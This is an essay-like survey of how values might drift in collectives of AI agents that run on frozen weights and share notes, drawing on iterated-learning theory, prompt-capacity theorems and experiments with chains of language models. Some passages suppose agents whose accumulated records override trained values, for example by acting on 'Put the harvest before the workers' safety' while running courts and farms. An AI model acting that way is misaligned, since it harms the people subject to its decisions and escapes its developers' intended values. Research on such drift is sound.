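Birds allow a cleaner test of whether a bias is inborn, because researchers can control everything the birds hear. Young male zebra finches learn their song from adult males, and a male raised without hearing one sings an odd song, often with unusually long or noisy notes. In 2009 Olga Fehér and colleagues reported in *Nature* on an experiment that used such males as tutors. They kept some young birds in soundproof boxes, each with one isolated tutor, and later used these pupils to tutor the next generation. They also founded a small colony with an isolated male. In both settings, the young birds copied their tutors but changed certain features of the song. The changes accumulated, and within three or four generations the songs resembled those of wild finches.

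No bird in these lineages had learned from a normal singer. The first isolated males must have had the inborn bias, yet it wasn't enough for any of them to produce a normal song alone. A researcher who studied only one generation would have badly underestimated the bias's effect on the lineage. For the same reason, testing one language model on its own may be a poor guide to what a chain of models would produce. Researchers have begun to run such chains.

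Wild finches still have individual songs and local dialects, so the bias leads each lineage to a recognisable kind of song but leaves many details open. Moral universals seem to follow the same pattern. Nearly every society approves of property rights, but societies differ over what people may own.

### What else decides where a culture ends up

Griffiths and Kalish's result leaves no role for the world that people talk about. Amy Perfors and Daniel Navarro showed that this follows from assuming that the world's structure doesn't affect which language is likely. When they dropped the assumption, the learners' long-run languages depended on both their biases and the structure of the world, and experiments with people supported this result. Norms should depend on circumstances at least as much as languages do. Keeping a stray goat may start a feud in a herding society but mainly draw complaints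 from the neighbours in a city. The same inborn bias could therefore lead the two societies to different norms.

The theory also assumes that every learner has the same prior, but people differ. Josserand, Allassonnière-Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, simulated networks in which a minority of learners had a bias. These learners adapted to the unbiased majority, but the shared language also moved partway towards the minority's preference. In an earlier study of chains of learners with different biases, those with the strongest biases had the most influence ("extremists win", in Josserand and colleagues' summary).

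The goat example shows why. If 90% of learners have no bias, 10% have a prior of 0.99 for A, and all of them sample, the average prior for A is about 55%, but A holds about 62% of the time. This is because the unbiased learners change their minds in both directions, while the strongly biased ones almost never move away from A. Still, a minority can be too small to change much. Josserand and colleagues estimate that about 1% of Romanian speakers can't pronounce the rolled *r*, and the language has kept it. Copies of a single AI model fit the assumption of identical learners better than people do.

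People also choose whom to learn from. Xu and colleagues treat this as the cultural counterpart of natural selection, and treat biased learning as the counterpart of mutation. In a large population, the share *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of people who hold option *i* settles where

*x*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q*<sub>*ij*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> / *f̄*.

Here *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is how attractive teachers who hold *j* are to learners, and *f̄* is the average. If all teachers are equally attractive, this gives the same long-run distribution as a single chain.

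A norm can become much more or less common when some people are imitated more than others. Among the villagers who see two examples and pick the likeliest norm, 95% hold A, the norm of returning stray goats. If people who keep stray goats grow rich, and learners become twice as likely to imitate any one person who keeps them as any one who returns them, that share falls to about 37%, even though the inborn bias hasn't changed. Conquest and control of schools could have the same effect, and may explain why some values last for centuries among people who would otherwise have drifted away from them.

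Usefulness also affects what a culture keeps. Smith describes chains of people who learned an invented language and passed it on. When people only had to remember the language, it lost words until they could barely use it to tell objects apart. When pairs used it to communicate before passing it on, it kept its distinctions and developed regular parts that speakers could recombine. Similarly, a rule about goats that is easy to learn but settles no disputes may not last, even if it suits people's biases.

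### From colour words to values

None of these experiments measured what people want. *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2021) extends the approach from language to technology, but improving a tool is also different from adopting a new aim. People have little reason to resist learning which colours count as red, whereas a slaveholder told that slavery is wrong has a fortune to lose. The simple chains leave out such personal stakes, as well as the ways people argue about values, punish those who break norms, and sometimes hold out against everyone around them.

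The chains also give each learner little evidence, whereas children see thousands of examples of how their society treats property, and adults state the rule outright. With that much evidence, drift should be slow. Written laws and scriptures resemble the copying version of the drawing experiment, in which the original stays in view. But much of moral life leaves room for bias. A law against theft doesn't settle whether it covers a starving man who takes bread, and a child may see few examples of such cases.

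Nobody has measured people's priors over most values, and experience may alter those priors. Smith finds it increasingly untenable to assume that language learners' biases are fixed and genetic. If growing up in a society changes how people learn from later evidence, their priors are partly a product of culture and can drift with it.

These gaps make it hard to predict which values humanity would eventually settle on. The variety of human values shows that societies can reach a wide range of values and that teaching easily overrides a bias in any one person, but even with these gaps, it does not show that the genetic bound is loose. A bias that is easily overridden in each learner can still determine which values a group holds most of the time. The variety is therefore compatible with a narrow long-run distribution of values that most societies have not had time to reach.

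If people share such a bias on some question, unrelated societies should tend to move the same way from different starting points. The colour chains did this, but Australian and Pakistani views on obedience did not. The abolition of slavery is a better candidate for a shared bias, but the societies that abolished it did not do so independently. Their abolitionists read one another's pamphlets, and some countries, like Brazil, acted under foreign pressure.

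## Are frozen weights more like a genome or an adult mind?

In Griffiths and Kalish's chains, a culture drifts towards its learners' shared bias. Human learners start with biases from their genomes and then spend years growing up in a particular society. A new copy of a language model skips this stage and starts work with everything training put into its weights, including several languages and much of what people have written about right and wrong.

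If weights resemble a genome, human history is a fair guide to how far an AI collective's values could drift. If they resemble an adult's mind, a better guide would be how much adults change, especially those who can't form new memories.

### Counting the bits

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. That size is realistic, since *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) puts modern frontier models at trillions of parameters.

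In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) assumes that the brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with a thousand connections each. Identifying one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, so listing where all 10<sup>14</sup> connections go would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits.

| | Approximate size | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
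| Human genome | 750 MB | How a body and brain grow, and how the brain learns |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 TB | Language, facts, habits of reasoning and trained dispositions |
| List of an adult brain's connections | 460 TB | Inborn wiring and the results of a lifetime's learning |

The weights are about 2,700 times the size of the genome and about 1/230 the size of the wiring list, so they are proportionally closer to the brain in size. But these figures measure capacity, and the useful information could be far smaller. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes makes a similar comparison and concedes that a hundred trillion connections in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. Megabytes are also an odd measure for the genome, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues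 is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm.

The amount of information in a genome or a set of weights doesn't by itself show how firmly it fixes values. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, but nobody supposes that its aims are correspondingly firmer. An encyclopaedia holds a great deal of information without aiming at anything. A small amount of information can bound behaviour tightly if it acts directly on choices, much as a single stored number in a thermostat keeps a room at a certain temperature.

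### How much a small genome can fix

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to specify every one. The human genome is several hundred thousand times too small for that, even if every letter described wiring, so it has to hold rules for growing a brain instead. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is inborn, so genes can fix a lot of it in advance. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. Pups fostered by a mother of the other species still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Their genes somehow produce a particular shape of tunnel through a few rules about wiring.

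In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether compressed rules could produce a specific skill. They used a large network that recognises handwritten digits and has about 600,000 weights, and a small "genomic" network with only about 2,000. The small network took labels for any two neurons in the large one and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to its weights, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle.

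A large network with weights generated by the small one recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98% after full training and 10% by guessing. Even a genome a thousand times smaller than the network gave 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the skill depended on how the rules had arranged the connections. The skill was also narrow, since networks that started with the digit rules learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started from random weights.

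So a small genome can encode strong, specific biases, and its small size doesn't show that it bounds human values only loosely. But digits are an easy case, because the pixels always arrive at the same input neurons. The concept of property forms as a child learns, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it.

This problem is central to shard theory, an account by the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope in which values form during a person's life as rewards strengthen some patterns of thought. In their view, genes can't make people fear death by detecting thoughts of death, because no gene could locate those thoughts. *The heritability of human values* criticises the theory with evidence from behaviour genetics. Someone replying in the discussion guesses that the brain's inborn reward system would take thousands of lines of code to describe, and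 that an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

The critique doesn't refute the argument about location, because genes that make someone more anxious or more sociable would make attitudes heritable without encoding any attitude. But genes may also influence learned concepts indirectly. Animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, and a brain that learns to predict the signals from those circuits will come to care about food and threats wherever it stores the concepts.

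Developers have an easier job than evolution had because they can adjust a model after it has learned what lying is, by rewarding honest answers and penalising dishonest ones. Training can therefore shape dispositions that depend on learned concepts, whereas genes must shape the learning beforehand. This is a reason to expect frozen weights to bound an AI collective's aims more tightly than genes bound human values, if the training worked as its designers intended.

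### Three ways to draw the comparison

Tallam likens a model's pretrained layer to an inherited endowment. On this analogy, the weights are a genome, each new copy is a newborn, and its context is its upbringing. Zador gives this some support by pointing out that training a network has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning".

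Byrnes proposes a different mapping, with the program code in the role of the genome:

- The human genome corresponds to the code for training and running a model.
- Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training.
- An adult's way of thinking and acting corresponds to the trained model.

In this analogy, human engineers take the place of evolution because they write the code, and training a new model from scratch on different text is like raising a child in another society. The variety of human values would then suggest that separately trained models could differ a great deal, but we could infer little from it about one model that nobody retrains.

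Comparing code to a genome leaves open whether the grown brain keeps learning. Byrnes notes that people revise their knowledge every second, even mid-conversation, and that without these revisions a person would be like an amnesiac. A model with frozen weights fits that description. Its closest human counterpart is an educated adult who forms no new long-term memories but keeps notebooks, much like the diarist in Xu, Dai and Zhang's comparison.

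| Weights as | A new copy resembles | What to expect of drift |
|---|---|---|
| A genome | A newborn | A wide range of values, since each copy takes its values from its context |
| A grown brain that still learns | An adult | Gradual change that lasts after its cause has gone |
| An adult with notebooks and no new memories | The same adult every morning | Change that lasts only as long as the notes do |

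Frozen weights are unlike a newborn's mind because a new copy of a model can argue either side of a dispute over who owns a stray goat before anyone has taught that copy anything. They are also unlike the mind of an adult who still learns, because the weights don't change. Mirtaheri and colleagues write a model's behaviour as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | *c*), where θ is the weights and *c* is the context. If the weights are fixed, restoring the original context restores exactly the original probabilities, whereas no human adult can undo an experience so completely.

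Tallam's experiment fits the notebook comparison. His agent stayed concise and decisive after he restored its original self-description, but he had left its memories in place. If he had deleted those too, the agent would have had to return to its old manner. But an institution may be unable to delete its records, because it needs them to run the water supply.

People can change their values as adults, as many Canadians did on homosexuality between 2000 and 2020. Drift in human values therefore doesn't depend entirely on new generations. But those Canadians kept their new opinion without rereading the arguments, while a model with frozen weights would need the arguments, or a record of its conclusion, in its context each time.

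### Culture is already in the weights

Reading is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for genes to have evolved specially for it. Yet literate people have brain mechanisms dedicated to reading, and they acquired these mechanisms from teachers, parents and books. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Heyes uses literacy as her clearest example of a wider thesis that culture builds ways of thinking as well as supplying things to think about.

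Heyes argues that language, imitation, moral thinking and the ability to work out what others believe are also "cognitive gadgets". She thinks the genetic starter kit for the human mind is extensive but very similar to those of other animals, and that genetic evolution made only small changes to it. Compared with our primate ancestors, we are friendlier, pay more attention to other people from birth, and are better at general learning and self-control. A newborn prefers face-like patterns and the sound of speech, which keeps its attention on the people who can teach it. She explicitly rejects Lumsden and Wilson's short leash.

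Her claims about language and understanding other minds are controversial, and she acknowledges that other researchers interpret the same evidence as showing genetic adaptations. Literacy is enough to make the point about model weights. A model learns from human writing, so its weights hold some of the ways of reading, arguing and explaining that people developed over many centuries, as well as a great deal of information. If Heyes is right about morality, they also hold some of the mental processes people use to make moral judgements.

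This matters for the argument from human history. Suppose two societies diverged partly because their children grew up with different ways of thinking, not just different opinions. Agents on frozen weights can't diverge that way as easily. They can write down a new method of reasoning, and a copy can read and follow it, but the copy interprets the instructions with the same weights it had before, whereas learning to read changes a child's brain.

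Zador also points out that developers often start a new neural network with all the connections of an old one. Animals inherit only what the genome can encode, and the rest is lost unless the young learn it again. A society may therefore fail to pass on a value to each child born, whereas a new copy of a model keeps everything that training stored.

Most people grow up in one or two cultures, whereas a large model's weights are trained on text from many periods and places. That text probably includes defences of slavery as well as the abolitionists' replies. With a suitable prompt, the model can write like either side, so it may be able to express more varied values than any one adult could adopt.

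An aim, in the sense used here, is whatever an agent's choices consistently favour, even if the agent is only playing a role. An actor can play a slaveholder convincingly without wanting to own anyone, and perhaps a prompted model does something similar. But if shared records kept every copy in that role for years, and the copies ran courts and farms accordingly, it would make little difference to the people subject to them that the same weights could also have produced an abolitionist.

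### Why some alignment writers reject the comparison

The dispute over genomes began with a different question, whether AI systems would suddenly become far more capable, as humans did. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that the human case depended on an unusual waste of learning, in which nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step.

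Once people could pass on some of what they had learned, evolution no longer limited the pace of progress. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. AI developers never had to overcome this loss of learning between generations, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model directly.

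He illustrates the point with a fictional carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from this about their own cars. Similarly, he says, if we know why something happened in human evolution and that cause is absent from AI, the human case is no evidence about AI.

Pope applies this to values too. He argues that modern people are fresh "training runs", since each brain learned from scratch in its own environment. He is replying to some writers who treat the difference in behavior between people in modern cities and their distant ancestors as a case of a trained system behaving badly in new surroundings. His argument weakens the inference from human history to frozen weights, because much of the change since 1700 came through children who grew up among different examples, and a frozen model is not retrained on new ones.

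But under Pope's rule, we have to consider each cause of human variety separately. People's values also changed because they read, argued, copied their neighbours and passed on the results, and AI agents can do all of those things. The Bayesian chains of Griffiths and Kalish require only that learners share a bias and get limited evidence from earlier learners. The chains would work equally well with newborns or amnesiac adults, although the biases would be very different.

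Byrnes objects to the evolution analogy for another reason. He expects engineers to design the learning algorithm themselves, as they designed earlier ones, and to keep it running while the system is in use. He allows that the analogy might hold if training instead produced a system that started with broad knowledge and could extend it indefinitely without further training. He cites an adult brain, copied and run forward in time, as proof that such a system is possible.

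He wrote when GPT-3 was the standard example of a language model, and doubted that its finite context would let it build up much new knowledge. Agents with external records have since made this case more plausible. In tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, such agents did nearly as well as agents whose weights also changed. But Byrnes's copied brain would still rewire itself as it ran, which frozen weights can't do.

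### What a context could do in principle

Several mathematicians have studied how much the input to a fixed model can change its behavior. Their results depend heavily on whether the input is a hard prompt or a soft prompt. A hard prompt is ordinary text, made up of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors fed directly into the network, and it need not correspond to any text. Agents that write notes to one another use hard prompts.

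In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that a suitable transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can approximate any function in a broad class given the right soft prompt. Proofs of this sort often rely on specially built weights. They also found sets of examples that no prompt of any length could make a given single transformer layer memorise.

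Hsu and Lai removed that requirement. They took a transformer with one attention layer and random weights, and showed that it too can approximate any function that meets certain smoothness conditions. The soft prompt holds a list of example inputs *x*<sub>*i*</sub> with their correct outputs *y*<sub>*i*</sub>. For a new input *x*, the network returns approximately

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *k*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) *y*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *k*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>), where *k*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>‖²/2*h*²).

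This is an average of the outputs stored in the prompt, which contains all the knowledge. The examples closest to *x* count most, and *h* sets how quickly their influence falls with distance.

For the smoothest functions considered, halving the error bound takes about three times as many examples if the inputs vary along one dimension, 64 times as many if they vary along ten, and about two million billion times as many if they vary along a hundred.

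A prompt can steer even random weights, which contain no values, towards almost any function. So a proof that some prompt could make a model act on a certain value tells us next to nothing about the model's own leanings. The proof shows only that the behaviour is possible, whereas drift also depends on how often agents would write such a prompt. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) similarly notes that proving a good prompt exists doesn't show that anyone could find it in practice.

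Ordinary text can also do a lot when a frozen model has external memory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected a frozen model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a memory it could read and write. By following a fixed set of prompts, the model exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any algorithm. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) notes that this result relied on outside software to pass information between the model and its memory, and argues that a language model can simulate such a machine without external memory.

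In principle, then, agents with notebooks could carry out any policy that someone can write as a program. The model's role in the simulation is like that of a clerk applying a rulebook one line at a time. A clerk could administer a cruel law this way without agreeing with it, as long as he never refused. But a model trained to refuse some instructions could stop the simulation at the first step it classifies as harmful.

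### Limits on ordinary text

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved several limits on what text prompts can do. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to produce every possible set of answers by changing only the prompt, if the prompt's length is at most polynomial in the answers' length. Finding the best prompt for a task is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

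Prompts much shorter than the answer have limited power, partly because there are far fewer short prompts than long answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>100</sup> prompts of 100 tokens and 50,000<sup>1,000</sup> answers of 1,000 tokens. Each prompt can make at most one answer more likely than not, so no 100-token prompt can do this for nearly all of those answers. Yu and colleagues also prove that a short prompt has less and less effect on each new token as the answer grows.

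Prompts that are much too long have the opposite problem. The question becomes such a small part of the input that the model gives nearly the same answer to every question with the same length and last token. A prompt whose length stays in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

These theorems don't establish a limit on drift, because a brief note about values could keep influencing an agent as it works. The proof that a prompt's effect fades compares the model with and without the prompt while holding the earlier part of the answer fixed. But a note that changes the first page of a plan can influence the tenth page through the first, even after its direct effect has gone. Agents can also reread the note each morning. And the theorems apply only beyond some length that depends on the model, which could be longer than any text an agent would produce.

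A value may also need far less text than a skill. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) found that the number of question-and-answer pairs a prompt can make a transformer memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, so teaching a model a thousand exceptions to a tax code would take a long prompt. A value such as "Put the harvest before the workers' safety" fits on one line and could affect thousands of decisions.

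### How hard the weights pull back

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) connects prompting to the Bayesian learners of the iterated-learning models. Training on many tasks gives a network something like a prior over them, and a prompt acts as evidence about which task the network now faces.

Suppose a model's weights set the odds at a million to one against its acting on some harsh value. Suppose also that each page of its records is ten times as likely to occur in a setting where agents hold that value as in one where they don't. If the pages are independent evidence, six of them bring the odds to even, and nine bring them to a thousand to one in favor. Without the pages, the odds return to a million to one against.

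The weights in this example have a strong influence and decide the outcome whenever the records are neutral, but nine contrary pages are enough to overcome them. How tight the bound looks depends on whether a long-running institution would ever accumulate nine such pages. An actual model may also not weigh evidence so neatly. For example, pages that repeat one another should count for less than independent ones.

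This kind of evidence cannot produce every behaviour. If the prior gives a value zero probability, no number of pages will produce it. Even a broad prior has gaps. A model trained on coins of every bias, all equally common, can learn to predict any single coin from a record of its tosses. But no record will make it expect a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time and nothing in between, because more tosses always concentrate its estimate around a single figure. Genewein and colleagues conclude that prompting has some limits that only changing the weights can overcome.

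Another result blurs the distinction between weights and context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that, within one block of a transformer, adding a context has exactly the same effect as removing it and making a small change to the weights. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its input *a* by a matrix of weights *W*, and the context changes that input to *a* + δ. The layer would give the same output without the context if its weights were

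*W*′ = *W* + (*W*δ)*a*<sup>T</sup> / (*a*<sup>T</sup>*a*),

because multiplying *W*′ by *a* gives *W*(*a* + δ). *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to newer designs. In its tests on the model Gemma 3, a patched copy without the context produced the same text as the original did with it.

So a context can stand in for a change to the weights, but only a limited one. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while the patch is built from two lists of 4,000. The patch also depends on *a*, so it differs from one token to the next, and it disappears with the context. Retraining could change all 16 million numbers, and those changes would remain after the context ended.

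None of these theorems shows how well a value holds up when developers have deliberately trained it into the weights. Researchers would have to measure that, for example by giving a model more and more text that favours a rival value and recording how much it takes to change the model's choices. They could then see whether trained honesty takes more text to override than, say, a taste for short sentences. The drift score of Menon and colleagues would suit such a test, with a trained value in place of an instructed goal. The source of the text also matters, because most of what an agent reads in a collective will come from other copies, whose writing reflects the same weights.

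## What happens when language models learn from one another's text?

Griffiths and Kalish's theory predicts that when copies of one model keep rewriting one another's text, the starting text will gradually stop influencing the output, and the model's bias will determine the result, even if that bias is weak.

Researchers have run many chains in which language models with frozen weights learn from one another's text. If chains with very different starts end up alike, the weights determine where the culture goes. If they stay different, its history matters too. Most of the experiments measured wording, names or beliefs, and only a few came close to measuring values.

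### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and asked for a new version. A fresh copy of the model then received only that version and the same instruction, and so on, in a chain of 50 steps. They used six models from 2024 or earlier, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination, 1,800 in total. Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

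Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero, however rude the first text was. Positivity was much more persistent. When models rephrased the texts, the mix of cheerful and gloomy ones after 50 steps looked much like the mix at the start. The mix changed more under the two looser instructions.

To measure how much of the start survived, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of chains:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score.

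The slope *s* is the share of any initial difference that remains after 50 steps. If *s* is 0, all the chains end up alike, and if it is 1, they stay as far apart as they began. When *s* is below 1, repeating the process moves the chains toward a resting point at *I*/(1 − *s*), which they call an attractor, with strength 1 − *s*. To use invented numbers, if *I* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.8, the resting point is 0.5, but a text that starts at 1.0 will still be at 0.9 after 50 steps and 0.82 after 100. So chains can share a resting point and still differ for a very long time because of where they started.

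By this calculation, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest ones. The pull was strongest with "continue", weaker with "take inspiration" and weakest with "rephrase". This fits the Bayesian models. An instruction to keep the meaning limits the effect of a model's bias, much as seeing ten goats instead of two limited the effect of a villager's.

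However, the straight line is only an approximation. With Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, positivity settled into two clusters, which a single resting point can't describe. Errors in scoring the first text would also make chains seem to depend less on that text than they did.

A model's first answer could be a poor guide to later text in the chain. When told to take inspiration, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic. Earlier experiments with chains are consistent with this. Perez and colleagues cite work by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which frozen models showed human-like biases, including ones about gender stereotypes. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of models that repeatedly rewrite programs, describes similar cumulative distortion in chains of translations.

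Of the four properties, toxicity is the closest to a trained value, because developers deliberately train models to avoid it. Perez and colleagues compared two models with their "base" versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. That training seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity, but the base versions were already moving towards a similar level. This is modest evidence that training can make a disposition more robust in a chain, though a story can lose its insults without any change in its writers' aims.

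### Lighthouses and cathedrals

Chains can also alternate between text and pictures. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL, which draws pictures from descriptions, to LLaVA, which describes pictures. Each description was at most 50 words long and became the prompt for the next picture.

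The researchers chose 100 starting descriptions that were as unlike one another as possible. They ran each at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. This gave 700 chains of 100 rounds each. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. After some rounds the pictures showed people reading in a library, and by the end they showed a luxurious red room.

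Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Temperature affected how much each picture differed from the last but had little effect on which motifs appeared. The same kind of convergence occurred across 16 pairings of four picture generators with four describers, each run from 40 starting points. The choice of describer accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much each picture differed from the last, compared with 0.2% for the choice of generator.

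This is strong evidence that frozen models can erase almost everything about a starting point. But the chains ended on a dozen different motifs, so the starting point or luck may have determined which one each chain reached. In a few longer runs, the pictures mostly stayed with one motif and occasionally switched to another. A chain that rarely switches could show lighthouses for hundreds of rounds even if cathedrals were more common in the long run.

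The figure of 12 is also less reliable than it seems, because the sorting method has to put every description in some group and the groups are broad, with one covering both landscapes and animals. Hintze and colleagues accept that the 50-word limit may have exaggerated the convergence. Their request for "vivid, artistic terms" may have added to it, since that wording probably favours picturesque subjects such as lighthouses over everyday objects.

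An AI collective that ran a city would rarely have to fit all its information into 50 words. But handover notes and summaries also limit what gets passed on, and details that the models treat as unremarkable may be lost first.

### Using a chain to find a model's prior

If a chain of Bayesian learners ends at their shared prior, researchers can run the chain to find out what the prior is. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did this with GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. For lifespans, each round had two steps:

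1. GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live.
2. A program picked a random age between 1 and that prediction, which became the man's age in the next round.

The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. Predictions stopped changing systematically after about two rounds for lifespans and about 11 for film earnings. In another task, GPT-4 read about experiments on proteins and genes and estimated how strongly one affected the other. The distribution of answers was the same by the seventh or eighth round whether the chains started with strong effects or weak ones.

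The coin task most clearly shows a weak bias shaping a whole chain. GPT-4 saw the results of ten tosses and estimated how often the coin would land heads. That estimate then set the probability of heads for the next ten tosses. Zhu and Griffiths note that a prior only weakly affects any one estimate in this task, because the tosses are good evidence. Yet over 12 rounds the estimates clustered near 0 and 1, as if nearly every coin almost always landed on one side. Earlier experiments with people gave a similar result.

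The evidence that these end states are GPT-4's priors is weaker. If they are, they should help to predict its other answers. For causes that produce an effect, predictions based on the chains' end states had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's separate judgements, compared with 0.85 for predictions that assumed no bias. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the predictions that assumed no bias had a slightly smaller average error.

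*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) also questions the method's assumption that a model samples its answers in proportion to their probability. Some models may instead give the most likely answer every time, and a chain could then greatly exaggerate the prior, as in the two-goat village. This may be a small problem for predicting a collective, since we want to know where the chain ends, whatever the prior is.

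GPT-4's chains all concerned matters of fact. A model could expect most coins to be unfair without wanting them to be.

### How a group settles on a name

Agents in a collective would talk to many others, whereas each copy in a chain hears from only one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 agents all running on the same model, and repeated the experiment with four models. Randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

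Groups nonetheless settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for every model except the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 did so too. The winning letter varied from run to run, so chance events early on had a lasting effect. But some letters won much more often than others, and which letters these were depended on the model. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly picked A from the start, and the groups always settled on it.

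Some of these favourites did not show up in tests of single agents. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memories chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third meeting, agents chose M about 56% of the time. The difference came from how they reacted to mixed experiences:

| First meeting | Second meeting | Third choice |
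|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M, 85% of the time |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q, 45% of the time |

The two rows are mirror images, so an unbiased agent would choose M in the first as often as Q in the second. The weights had a bias towards M that appeared only after one or two failures, so a test without any history could not find it. As more agents chose M, more of their matches were on M, which reinforced the habit. To predict where a collective will go, researchers may therefore need to test models in the situations that a group creates, as well as individually.

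Once a group had agreed on a letter, it normally kept it indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter, and counted how many it took to convert everyone else. It took 2% in one case with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, and 67% in one case with Llama 2. The groups gave up their model's weaker letter more easily than its stronger one, and Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter switched on their own.

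The experiment therefore shows both a bias that the agents share and a lasting effect of the group's history. Which is stronger depends on the model and on the convention the group already has. The letters had no value in themselves, and the agents' only goal was to match. Many human conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, also matter mainly because people need to match, but the content of a rule about who may own another person matters in itself.

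### Luck in small groups, bias in large ones

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) asked when luck decides such a contest and when bias does. His groups of GPT-4o agents had to name an object and got no points for agreeing. When the choice was between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run in groups of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

In his model of the process, each agent holds a probability for each name. A speaker picks a name at random according to those probabilities, and the listener moves part of the way towards it:

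*x*′ = (1 − α)*x* + α*y*,

where *x* is the listener's old set of probabilities, *y* is the message and α is how quickly the listener adapts. An agent that is evenly split between Dog and Cat still has to say one of them, and the listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence. If agents could send their exact probabilities instead, a group that began evenly split would stay that way for ever. Tanaka calls this random movement towards agreement "memetic drift", after genetic drift, in which gene variants become common by chance. It is different from value drift, which can have any cause.

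A simpler model shows why group size matters so much. Suppose the agents start evenly split between the two names and sometimes switch. Whenever the number of Cat agents changes, it is 1% more likely to go up than down. The chance that all *N* agents end up using Cat is then 1/(1 + 1.01<sup>−*N*/2</sup>).

| Agents | Chance that Cat wins |
|---|---|
| 8 | 51% |
| 80 | 60% |
| 800 | 98% |

In a group of eight, a short run of luck can decide the outcome before a 1% advantage has much effect. In a group of 800, Dog would need hundreds more lucky changes than unlucky ones to win. In Tanaka's model, longer messages also strengthen bias relative to luck, because each one reveals more of what the speaker thinks, while faster adaptation strengthens luck.

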